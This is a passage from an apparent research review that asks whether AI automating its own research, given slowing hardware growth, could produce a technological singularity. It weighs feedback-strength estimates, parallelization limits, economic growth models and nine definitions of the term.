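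A developer could settle more of this by giving its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but the experiment would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in the experiment, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

#### What past innovations needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 pretraining innovations found in two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3. For each innovation, he estimated the compute used in the original paper's experiments and the speed of the hardware.

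Many innovations needed surprisingly little computation. The experiments behind the transformer, the design used in most current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which a single H100 running at full speed could do in about 11 hours. Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible number of operations. Some of these were more efficient ways to do the same calculation, so they could be checked without training a whole model. Testing them could still require a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips, was tested on a system about as fast as 50 H100s.

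About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, and about half with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

This is good evidence that chip shortages don't stop researchers from having valuable ideas, but it is weaker evidence about the pace of progress. Barnett counted published successes, not the failed experiments that preceded them, and most of the papers didn't include tests at large scale. His figures are therefore lower bounds on the compute researchers used. Researchers might have needed less than these figures, because people with fewer chips would probably use them more carefully. The catalogue also gives every innovation equal weight, although a few may account for most of the progress.

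Excluding innovations that needed almost no computation, the compute used per innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 1.9- to 3.4-fold), which suggests that compute could become more of a constraint. If that growth continues to 2028, the median innovation will take about 10²⁴ operations, 25,000 times as many as the transformer took. Barnett accepts that limits at that level might slow progress. However, the growth could have occurred because newer ideas require more compute or because researchers use more when they have it.

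#### Improvements that only work at scale

Researchers may be able to discover a method on a few chips but benefit from it only in a large model. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), whose work Cunningham and colleagues review, estimated that pretraining efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Over five years, those rates compound to gains of 98-fold and less than eightfold, respectively.

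Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the possible consequences with an extreme case:

capability = training compute × the smaller of algorithmic efficiency and training compute

If efficiency is 10 and training compute is 100, capability is 1,000, and doubling efficiency doubles capability. Once efficiency reaches 100, capability stays at 10,000 until the developer gets more compute. Researchers could keep inventing better algorithms, but slow hardware growth would delay the benefits.

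Developers expected to have ever more compute, so they had good reason to look for methods that suit large training runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit smaller ones, as university researchers already do. Cunningham and colleagues also report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pretraining performance 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year, at what is now a very small scale. Large improvements are therefore possible without more training compute, although the research that produced them used a growing stock of chips.

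### Many researchers working at once

Estimates of λ come from research communities of ordinary size, so applying them to millions of AI researchers is a big extrapolation. The standard model assumes that doubling the research input always speeds up progress by the same factor, which implies that enough researchers could make any improvement in minutes.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) argues that this is implausible. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. Training runs and experiments also contain calculations that must wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments to run at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one.

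Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology" to the model, meaning the tools that allow people or AI systems to divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. At any time, this technology limits how much research input is useful. What happens after AI takes over the research depends on how fast that limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the research input, the standard model's result still holds.
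- If it rises more slowly than the research input but faster than technology in general, growth still explodes, but later.
- If it rises only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate but won't make it accelerate indefinitely.

In this model, an explosion on fixed hardware still requires λ to be greater than β, but that is no longer sufficient. Trammell concedes that AI systems may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of training, and can share code and experimental records. That could produce a large one-time gain. But copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may explore far fewer ideas than a thousand people would.

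Trammell suggests measuring the limit by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem and a fixed amount of time. One suitable problem is NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as quickly as possible. In a related 2026 test, described by Cunningham and colleagues, METR varied how much an agent could spend on the problem. The agent found the first improvements cheaply, but its progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and the returns to spending on it declined much more slowly.

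This suggests that current agents quickly use up the easy improvements, which would make a large AI workforce much less productive than its size implies. But the agent's results came from a single run on one task, and the test doesn't separate the limits of working in parallel from the problem getting harder. Better agents might also find improvements that this one missed.

### How strong the feedback was in 2026

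Cunningham and colleagues combine the available evidence into one calculation. Instead of assuming that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles AI labour, they follow the effect through AI capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The strength of the feedback is the product of three numbers:

1. λ/β, which they set at 1.
2. The gain in ECI points when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. They put this at 6.5 points, equal to about 4.5 points per doubling.
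3. The proportional rise in research input from one more ECI point, for which they have almost no direct evidence.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates even when staff and compute stay fixed. With the first two values, each ECI point would have to raise the research input by about 15 per cent for the product to reach 1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

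For comparison, Cunningham and colleagues estimate the average gain since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its programming tool, Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Early studies had not established that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points averages about 9 per cent a point. That would make the feedback a little over half as strong as it needs to be, and Cunningham and colleagues conclude that it isn't yet self-sustaining.

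#### How robust the result is

The 9 per cent figure is probably too high. The fourfold gain behind it is self-reported by Anthropic, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR put their own gains at 1.4- to 2-fold, or only 2 to 4 per cent per ECI point. Faster researchers also don't get more chips. If labour accounts for a third of research costs and contributes in proportion, making it four times as productive raises the total research input by only 59 per cent, or 3 per cent per ECI point.

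At 3 per cent, the feedback would need to be about five times as strong to sustain itself. A factor of five is the lower end of the range Naam estimated in September. Much of Naam's apparent disagreement with Cunningham and colleagues may therefore depend on whether a gain in engineers' productivity counts as an equal gain in research input.

However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those points added about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Adjusting for labour's share of costs lowers this to 6 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the effect of each point to keep rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

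Faster algorithmic progress would also lower the threshold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, λ/β is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, below the estimate of 9. But that growth rate implies faster gains than Anthropic's models have made. Combined with four- to fivefold growth in training compute and 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain, it implies about 25 ECI points a year, while the models took more than a year to gain 16. Lowering the 6.5 to match the actual gains brings the threshold back to 11 per cent or more.

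The conclusion that feedback was below the threshold therefore holds under several changes to the inputs, though not all. It is least secure if AI assistance has become much more useful in the past few months, and outsiders have almost no data for that period.

#### What the developers report

Most of the evidence for stronger feedback comes from the developers. Anthropic reports that the lines of code its engineers merge each day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also compared its staff's research decisions with Claude's. Models released in 2025 made the better decision about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

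None of these figures measures the pace of AI progress. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without making eight times as many discoveries. Choosing the better of two research directions is closer to what λ and β describe, but a 64 per cent success rate is a modest advantage. OpenAI's figure shows how highly the company values AI labour, not what it gets from that labour. If OpenAI's total research input is now growing much faster than algorithmic efficiency, λ/β could even be lower than estimates from past data.

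OpenAI's own data on research tasks, discussed earlier, show that agents are succeeding more often on long tasks, but Naam interprets the data as showing that they are becoming reliable only slowly. This makes them better suited to work that researchers can easily check, such as making training code run faster.

Progress on such work can come in temporary spurts. If two parts of a training process each use half of the compute and AI can improve only one of them, the whole process can become at most twice as efficient, even if the improved part no longer needs any compute. Cunningham and colleagues also think "narrow" capabilities, such as optimising code, are more likely to accelerate in the near term than the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

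#### How much slowing the feedback can offset

Feedback below the threshold can still partly make up for slowing hardware. Suppose that staff, experimental compute and training compute all grow at the same rate, and that λ/β is still 1. Let k be the strength of the feedback, where k = 1 is the threshold. In the long run, effective compute grows 1/(1 − k) times as fast as it would without feedback.

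| Rise in research input per ECI point | Feedback strength k | Long-run growth rate of effective compute, compared with no feedback | Input growth that matches threefold growth without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.19 | 1.2 times | 2.4-fold a year |
| 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 times | 1.6-fold a year |
| 15% | About 1 | No upper limit | None needed |

With the 9 per cent estimate, growth in staff and compute could fall from threefold to 1.6-fold a year and AI would still progress as fast as it did before the feedback existed. The feedback would therefore offset most of the slowdown expected if spending on compute grew only as fast as the world economy, since cheaper chips would still allow compute to grow about 1.5-fold a year. With the 3 per cent estimate, the feedback would offset only a small part of that slowdown.

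In both cases, the feedback multiplies growth from other sources. If staff and compute stopped growing, progress would become sub-exponential. With λ and β both equal to 1, algorithmic efficiency would eventually grow in proportion to time to the power of 2.3 on the 9 per cent estimate, and to the power of 1.2 on the 3 per cent estimate.

### Feedback into hardware

AI systems could also address the cause of the slowdown by helping to design and manufacture chips and build data centres. A shortage of ideas is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because Bloom and colleagues' figures for semiconductors imply a λ/β of about 5, much higher than the estimates for AI software.

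For example, suppose that AI permanently raised the research effort on chips tenfold. With β at 0.2 and λ at 1, engineers could achieve a 32-fold gain, which takes ten years at the pace of Moore's law, in about 17 months. If λ were 0.5, it would take about four and a half years. These times cover only the research, and factories would still have to make the chips and power plants would have to supply the electricity to run them.

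| What AI would improve | What must follow before compute grows | Current delay |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designs for existing factories | New data centres for the chips | 1–2 years, or 2–3 for very large ones |
| Manufacturing methods | Upgraded chip factories | About 2 years |
| The number of chips produced | New advanced factories | 4–5 years |
| Power supply | Large power plants | 2–6 years |
| The machines that make chips | A new generation of machines | Possibly decades |

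Most of these delays are Epoch AI's estimates for projects that people plan and build. The last comes from *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Better chip designs for existing factories would have the quickest effect, because manufacturers could make the chips without new buildings and developers could install some of them in existing data centres. AI could also shorten the planning and design of construction projects. To shorten the building work by a large factor, it would probably need capable robots, which somebody would first have to manufacture.

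The research behind the 32-fold gain could therefore be finished before factories complete even one upgrade. If manufacturers skipped intermediate generations and went straight to the best design, they might get much of the benefit after one upgrade. But they need to learn from each generation before they can make the next, so faster research would probably not remove most of the delay.

#### Money as part of the feedback

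AI can raise hardware growth without improving chips, because better AI systems earn more money, which pays for more compute. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines this economic feedback with feedback between fields of research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together overcome diminishing returns, even if neither would alone. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors produced a singularity within six years.

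Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't change this result if automation spreads to other tasks quickly enough. A timescale of six years is still hard to reconcile with present construction times, since building one new advanced chip factory takes almost that long. An acceleration that fast would have to come mainly from software, from existing factories or from much faster construction.

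Cunningham and colleagues' version of the calculation can be used to estimate how strong the economic feedback would have to be. This estimate uses the lower feedback strength of 0.19, assumes that compute makes up the other two-thirds of research costs, and ignores the effects of data. Growth then becomes self-sustaining if each ECI point raises investment in compute by 7 to 8 per cent. AI developers' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If ECI scores rise by 12 to 15 points a year, revenue grows by about 7 to 9 per cent per point, so the combined feedback could already be at or above the threshold.

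That comparison overstates the feedback. Revenue has also grown because more companies have adopted AI, and investors, not customers, have funded most of the developers' spending. Revenue cannot keep tripling for long unless AI makes the whole economy grow faster, and there is little sign of this so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three.

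Local opposition can also slow data centre construction, and better technology doesn't remove the reasons for it. *The Economist*, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, reported that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

#### Whether hardware growth could become exponential again

A faster construction industry would speed up hardware growth, but the growth rate might still decline over time. In the lead-time model described earlier, each round of investment takes about four months longer than the one before, and a developer's compute passes a trillion dollars in value after 9.3 years. If AI halved every lead time, compute would reach that value in less than five years. But each round would still take about two months longer than the last, so growth would remain sub-exponential.

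For growth to become exponential again, AI would have to shorten lead times by a larger factor in every round. In the model, the round that takes the developer from $351 billion to $773 billion lasts well over two years. AI would have to cut that by more than half to match the first round's one year, and cut later rounds by even more. Automated factories that build other automated factories might eventually do this. Until then, AI would most plausibly make hardware expand faster, but the expansion would still slow down as projects become larger.

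## Whether a slowing trajectory would still be a singularity

If AI makes hardware expand faster but can't stop its growth rate from declining, and better software doesn't make up the difference, AI capability would grow sub-exponentially. Whether this would be a technological singularity depends on the definition, and Sandberg found nine in the literature.

### Nine meanings of the term

| Meaning | Some proponents | Does a sub-exponential path qualify? | Reason |
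|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart | No | The growth rate falls towards zero |
| Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of new technology | Gary Flake | Partly | Yearly gains can get larger, but the growth rate still falls |
| Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Good, Yudkowsky | Partly | Each system may design a better one, but the feedback can't keep the growth rate from falling |
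| Emergence of superintelligence | Singularity Institute | It can | The path may pass human level at any speed |
| Prediction horizon: people can't foresee what comes next | Vinge | It can | Superhuman systems may be unpredictable even if they improve slowly |
| Phase transition: a new form of organisation takes over | Valentin Turchin, Francis Heylighen | It can | AI may replace people in running the economy without accelerating |
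| Complexity disaster: increasing returns lead to instability and a crisis | Didier Sornette, Geoffrey West | Probably not | The increasing returns behind the crisis are missing |
| Inflexion point: growth turns from speeding up to slowing down | Theodore Modis | Yes | The start of the slowdown is itself the singularity |
| Infinite progress: something becomes infinite at a finite date | Few, if any | No | Every exponential eventually overtakes the path, so it stays finite |

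Sandberg identifies three main groups of meanings for "singularity": accelerating change, a prediction horizon, and an intelligence explosion that leads to superintelligence. A slowing trajectory rules out accelerating change. It is compatible with a prediction horizon and with superintelligence, but not with a self-sustaining intelligence explosion.

The two partial verdicts depend on the difference between yearly gains and growth rates. Suppose the crowding exponent λ is 1 and the difficulty exponent β is 1.5 in the feedback equation with fixed hardware. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency then raises the speed of progress by 41 per cent, so better technology brings faster development, but it also cuts the growth rate by 29 per cent.

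A phase transition may also require a jump in the growth rate, not just a change in who does the work. The economist Robin Hanson fitted the history of the world economy with three exponential modes. Output doubled every 224,000 years in the hunting mode, every 909 years in the farming mode and every 6.3 years in the industrial mode. Sandberg reads the shifts between these modes as past singularities, although the growth rate was roughly constant within each mode. AI on a slowing path could produce a third shift of this kind only if growth first jumped to a much higher rate.

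The complexity disaster comes partly from a model of cities by West and colleagues. In the model, a city with increasing returns grows towards infinity until it runs short of resources and collapses. Innovations can postpone the collapse, but they have to arrive at ever shorter intervals. On a sub-exponential path, each doubling takes longer than the last, so innovations don't have to keep arriving faster. A slowly growing economy can still have crises for other reasons.

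Defining the singularity as an inflexion point doesn't suit some slowing paths well, and few people who worry about a coming singularity mean anything like it. On the Gompertz path described earlier, yearly gains peak in year 19, which would be the date of the singularity. Regular growth with a damping coefficient of 0.2 has no such date, because its yearly gains keep increasing. The definition applies to that path only if "slowing down" refers to the growth rate. By that standard, the singularity in sales of AI computing power may have come in 2023, when sales grew sixfold. Sandberg describes a study of the history of physics that puts the midpoint of progress in 1925, so the singularity in physics would already be past.

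### Linear takeover

AI could overtake people without accelerating. Sandberg shows this with a simple model, based on a sketch by Yudkowsky, in which human ability stays fixed while machine ability rises at a constant rate.

Suppose human ability is 100 points and AI starts at 20 points and gains 2 a year. Its growth rate falls from 10 per cent a year at the start to 2 per cent when it reaches human level, 40 years later. If it keeps gaining 2 points a year and nearly all people score between 95 and 105, AI goes from below almost everyone to above almost everyone in five years.

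The takeover may look sudden even though progress has not sped up. Sandberg assumes that people notice differences close to human level much more than differences far below it, so apparent ability rises exponentially with actual ability. If apparent ability doubles with every ten points of actual ability, AI that is halfway to human level after 15 years seems only 3 per cent as able as a person. It seems half as able after 35 years and twice as able after 45.

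The model depends on human ability staying fixed. If better tools also raised human ability by 2 points a year, the gap would never close. AI ability must also have no ceiling, or one above human level.

Hanson's economic model of machine intelligence is similar, with cost in place of ability. At first, AI is too expensive to replace workers, so firms buy computers that complement them. Once the price falls below wages, firms switch to AI, and human wages fall along with computer prices. If computing costs kept falling roughly as they did under Moore's law, the transition could take only a few years. Sandberg calls this essentially a linear singularity, because technological progress doesn't have to speed up.

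Slower hardware growth would delay this transition but not prevent it. If an AI worker costs ten times as much as a human one, and its cost depends only on the price of computation, then 49 per cent yearly growth in computation per dollar would close the gap in about six years. If computation per dollar instead rose each year by the same amount as in the first year, this would take about 18 years.

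### From human level to ten times human level

Bostrom classified the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence by its length. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. According to Thorstad, Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff highly likely.

In the table, AI reaches human level while improving at a pace of one doubling a year. Only then do the paths diverge.

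| Path after human level | Years to 10 times human level | Bostrom's category | Years to 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 3.3 | Moderate | 10 |
| Fifth power of time (d = 0.2) | 4.2 | Moderate | 22 |
| Straight line (d = 1) | 13 | Slow | 1,440 |

Mild slowing hardly affects the first tenfold gain. It matters much more for the thousandfold gain in the last column, which is closer to what many advocates of the singularity have in mind. Thorstad quotes two of them, Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who set a minimum of 100 to 1,000 times human level.

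The slowdown could also begin before AI reaches human level. If growth starts to slow when AI is at 1 per cent of human level, AI takes about 11 years to go from human level to ten times that level on the fifth-power path, and 1,300 years on the straight line. On a straight line that starts from zero, this always takes nine times as long as reaching human level. AI that grows linearly can therefore pass quickly through the narrow range of human ability and still take centuries to far exceed it.

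The category depends on the initial doubling time as well as the shape of the path, because all the times in the table are proportional to that doubling time. If AI were doubling in ability every month when it reached human level, even the straight line would take only 13 months. If it were doubling every day, the fifth-power path would take four days, which is a fast takeoff. An explosion that had already begun to slow could fit this description.

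Bostrom's illustration had a rising growth rate. In the model Thorstad describes, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and becomes infinite after 18. If the doubling time stayed at 7.5 months, the thousandfold increase would take just over six years. Both would count as moderate takeoffs, but society would have about four times as long to respond to the second.

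### Stricter tests from economics

If "singularity" means accelerating change, any exponential growth qualifies, however slow. In the CITP post mentioned earlier, the computer scientist Edward Felten objects that exponential growth alone is not an explosion. His example is a savings account paying 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but takes about 230 years to grow tenfold.

Felten also argues that rapid growth in computing power doesn't bring equally rapid growth in what people want from it. Each doubling can help to find drugs or evaluate treatments, but health improves more like the savings account than like Moore's law. His point about exponential growth is right, so knowing whether growth is exponential reveals little about its consequences. Hardware growth that slowed from fivefold to 1.5-fold a year would still meet the definition of "accelerating change", while growth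 that slowed only slightly but never stopped slowing would not.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, set a higher standard. They distinguish two types of growth explosion:

- In a Type I explosion, the growth rate increases without bound but is finite at every date.
- In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

They think Kurzweil expects Type I around 2045, while Vinge appears to predict Type II. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calls a strict mathematical singularity physically impossible but accepts that AI could greatly accelerate economic growth. Trammell and Korinek's *Economic growth under transformative AI* includes two milder possibilities: a lower growth rate and a permanently higher one. The Industrial Revolution had the second effect, raising world growth from near zero to over 2 per cent a year.

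#### Slow technology, explosive output

If output follows a sub-exponential path, it fails both tests by definition. But output can explode even if technology improves on a sub-exponential path. This follows from the first example that Aghion and colleagues give, in which machines do all the work of producing goods. Output is then the capital stock multiplied by A, the output from each unit of capital, and its growth rate is

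growth of output = growth of A + (share of output invested × A) − depreciation

Aghion and colleagues let A grow exponentially, but the formula also works for slower growth. Suppose the economy invests 20 per cent of its output, capital loses 5 per cent of its value a year, and A starts at 0.3 and rises by 0.006 a year.

| Year | A | Growth of A | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 2% | 3% |
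| 50 | 0.6 | 1% | 8% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.7% | 14% |
| 200 | 1.5 | 0.4% | 25% |

A rises in a straight line, yet the growth rate of output increases without bound, which is a Type I explosion. This happens because machines produce more machines, and each improvement in A permanently raises the rate at which they do so. If A had a ceiling of 0.6, output growth would settle at 7 per cent a year. Over a few decades, it matters little whether A approaches a ceiling or keeps rising slowly without one, but in the long run this determines whether the economy explodes.

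In another example from Aghion and colleagues, output can become infinite even when machines do only half of the tasks in both production and research, as long as machines and people can replace each other easily enough. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) reaches a similar result for data and capital. Neither one can produce runaway growth alone, but together they can make output infinite at a finite date, even with steeply diminishing returns to data.

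Conversely, superintelligence can arrive without a growth explosion. Aghion and colleagues point out that if production needs physical tasks as well as cognitive ones, output depends on whatever is essential but hard to improve. Since the Second World War, computers have become about 10¹¹ times as fast, while power plants have become only modestly more efficient and face thermodynamic limits. Economic growth did not accelerate over that period. An economy could therefore contain a superintelligence and fail both tests.

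#### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked in US data for early signs of explosive growth. He dated the singularity to when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. In his view, the main question is whether information can easily replace other inputs, such as labour, energy and materials. If it can (an elasticity of substitution above 1), growth will rise, perhaps extremely rapidly. If it can't, better computers will eventually make no difference to growth.

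In Nordhaus's model, the productivity of capital rises by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity of substitution is 1.25. Economic growth then accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant, as the online commentary *Failed Singularity Model* points out. If productivity instead rose sub-exponentially but without limit, growth would still eventually pass 20 per cent, though it might take far longer. With an elasticity below 1, growth would never pass 20 per cent. Ease of substitution therefore matters more to Nordhaus's kind of singularity than the shape of technological growth.

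The model makes six predictions about supply.

| If a singularity is approaching | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth accelerates | Averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Rose by almost 0.5 percentage points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, ever faster | Fell by 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
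| Capital grows much faster than output | The ratio of capital to output fell slightly | Negative |
| Information capital makes up more of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% of capital in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth accelerates | Slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

A seventh test, of whether consumers spend a growing share of their money on industries with fast productivity growth, was also negative. Despite the two positive results, Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was "not near". In his simulation, growth passes 20 per cent when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its recent rate, the United States would reach that level around 2100.

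These data end before modern language models existed, so they can't settle the question now. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* argues that AI's progress since then warrants continued monitoring and a reassessment of the indicators. Ma (2026), in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*, reports the claim that US productivity growth doubled in 2025. One strong year is weak evidence, since Nordhaus averaged productivity growth over five years and warned that it can rise for reasons unrelated to information technology. Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* finds no sign of the new growth regime Kurzweil predicted. In the period it covers, US growth exceeded 3.5 per cent only in 2004, during the housing boom, and in 2021, after the pandemic recession.

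The tests also can't detect a singularity that begins abruptly. They rely on gradual changes in the whole economy, and an intelligence explosion inside a few AI companies might not affect wages or capital shares until it was well under way. A commenter on *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of the paper, accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity but added that a singularity a century away would still be among the most important facts about the future.

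### When the answer depends on the measure

Whether a path is sub-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. In chess, a player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's should win 64 per cent of the time. Felten notes that the ratings of chess programs rose in almost a straight line for over 30 years, while the computing power behind them grew exponentially. He suggests designing better machines might be similar. If the speed of progress depended only on the logarithm of a machine's intelligence, intelligence would grow barely faster than a straight line.

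But an Elo rating is itself a logarithm. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains that it comes from an underlying measure of strength, and that the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A 120-point gain roughly doubles those odds. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, while its odds against a fixed opponent double about every 2.4 years. Both descriptions are correct, and we can't determine from chess alone which scale suits the ability to design machines. For a feedback loop, the more useful measure is how long a system takes to make the next improvement, because time has a natural unit.

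Some of the nine verdicts depend on the scale. Progress that counts as accelerating change when measured in odds does not when measured in Elo points. "Ten times human level" also depends on the scale, since ten times the odds of winning is only 400 more Elo points. An inflexion point can disappear too. The logistic curve described earlier, which starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,024, has its largest yearly gain around year ten, but the gains shrink from the start if they are measured in doublings.

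Rescaling scores without changing their order doesn't change the date on which AI overtakes the best humans at a given task. Conclusions about superintelligence therefore depend less on the choice of scale than conclusions about acceleration do, although people may still disagree about which tasks matter. The prediction horizon and the phase transition don't depend on a numerical scale.

Many changes of scale also don't affect whether a quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without bound unless the other does. Similar measures therefore become infinite on the same date or not at all. A quantity and its logarithm are similar in this sense.

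Tests based on short stretches of data are less robust. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) proposes measuring the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1 per cent. If this number never exceeds 1, and certain limits on growth also hold, there can be no singularity. Suppose that capability rises at a speed proportional to its own 1.1th power, which leads to infinity at a finite date. The number is then 1.1 at every level of capability. If capability is instead measured by its natural logarithm, the number is only 0.5 when the logarithm is 5, and it exceeds 1 only after the logarithm passes 10. An observer using the logarithmic scale could therefore wrongly conclude from early data that no singularity was coming.

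#### An infinite time horizon

Whether progress counts as infinite can depend on which of two dissimilar measures is used. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the example of the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. If the system becomes perfectly reliable, this time is infinite, but its success rate is only 100 per cent.

Suppose the chance of a mistake in each hour of work falls in a straight line from 10 per cent to zero over five years.

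| Year | Chance of success in each hour | Average hours between mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 10 |
| 1 | 92% | 12.5 |
| 2 | 94% | 17 |
| 3 | 96% | 25 |
| 4 | 98% | 50 |
| 5 | 100% | Infinite |

The last column grows faster and faster and reaches infinity at the predicted date, while the middle column rises by two points a year. Physicists call this a coordinate singularity, meaning one that disappears under a different choice of measure. The edge of a black hole looked like a real singularity in the equations of 1916, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the coordinates.

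METR's time horizon is a similar measure. An infinite time horizon would mean an AI system could complete tasks like those in METR's tests with perfect reliability, whatever their length. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn as efficiently as people do, and that other systems might solve harder problems with less computing power. It also might not build its successor any faster, because the measure describes how long a system can work, not how quickly. Continued super-exponential growth in time horizons would therefore be weak evidence of a singularity in the sense of infinite progress, though it could be strong evidence that AI is becoming able to replace people in long projects.

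### Whether to keep the word for runaway growth

Thorstad takes a narrow definition of a singularity hypothesis from Ammon Eden and colleagues. It has three parts: a quantity, the claim that its growth will accelerate, and the claim that this will cause a discontinuity in human history. Thorstad's quantity is the general intelligence of self-improving AI systems, which has to keep growing rapidly until the systems are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future. A sub-exponential path fails the second part even if it eventually satisfies the third.

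Defining "singularity" this way makes sense because the claim of runaway growth makes the hypothesis distinctive and supplies its short timetable. That claim also needs the most evidence. Thorstad argues that sustained growth of this kind is so unusual that a few suggestive considerations can't make it credible. If defenders could respond to evidence of rising recalcitrance by dropping the growth claim and still calling the outcome a singularity, nobody could test the hypothesis.

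However, arguments against a narrowly defined singularity support only narrow conclusions. Thorstad distinguishes the claim he criticizes from weaker economic claims about AI, which he considers contentious but worth serious attention. His arguments against runaway growth don't show that AI will remain below human level or that its effects will be manageable. Sandberg complains that people make a related mistake when they assume every technological singularity involves a mathematical one and dismiss the whole subject as unphysical.

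Alternatively, the test could be whether AI surpasses people faster than society can adapt. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. The tenfold speed-up described earlier would preserve the path's shape, including its damping coefficient, but multiply the growth rate at every level of capability by ten.

Suppose that a government needs three years to pass and enforce a law on AI, starting when AI reaches human level. On the fifth-power path in the table of takeoff times, AI would be about six times as capable as people when the law took effect. If progress were ten times faster, growth would still be sub-exponential, but AI would be more than 3,600 times as capable by then. On the straight-line path, which would also remain sub-exponential, the same speed-up would raise the multiple from 3 to 22.

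With progress this fast, a company three months behind its rival would be behind by the equivalent of two and a half years at the earlier pace, which could let the leader take the whole market. Each new model might be so much more capable than the last that society would have no chance to learn from the harm done by moderately capable ones. Safety research and public debate would also have to speed up, and AI might help them less than it helps the development of new models.

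This is the more useful question for deciding how to prepare, but "singularity" is a poor name for its answer. A tenfold speed-up doesn't have to build on itself, and it may end. Readers could object to calling it a singularity because nothing is growing without limit. They would be right, but that doesn't affect whether a law is passed in time.

A full tenfold speed-up is also a demanding assumption if hardware growth is slowing, because hardware would have to improve ten times faster too. Suppose better algorithms and additional compute each double effective compute once a year. If AI makes algorithmic research ten times faster but factories and power plants keep their old pace, effective compute doubles 11 times a year instead of the 20 that a tenfold speed-up requires. The overall speed-up is then 5.5-fold, and it would be smaller still if researchers had to wait for chips to run their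 experiments.
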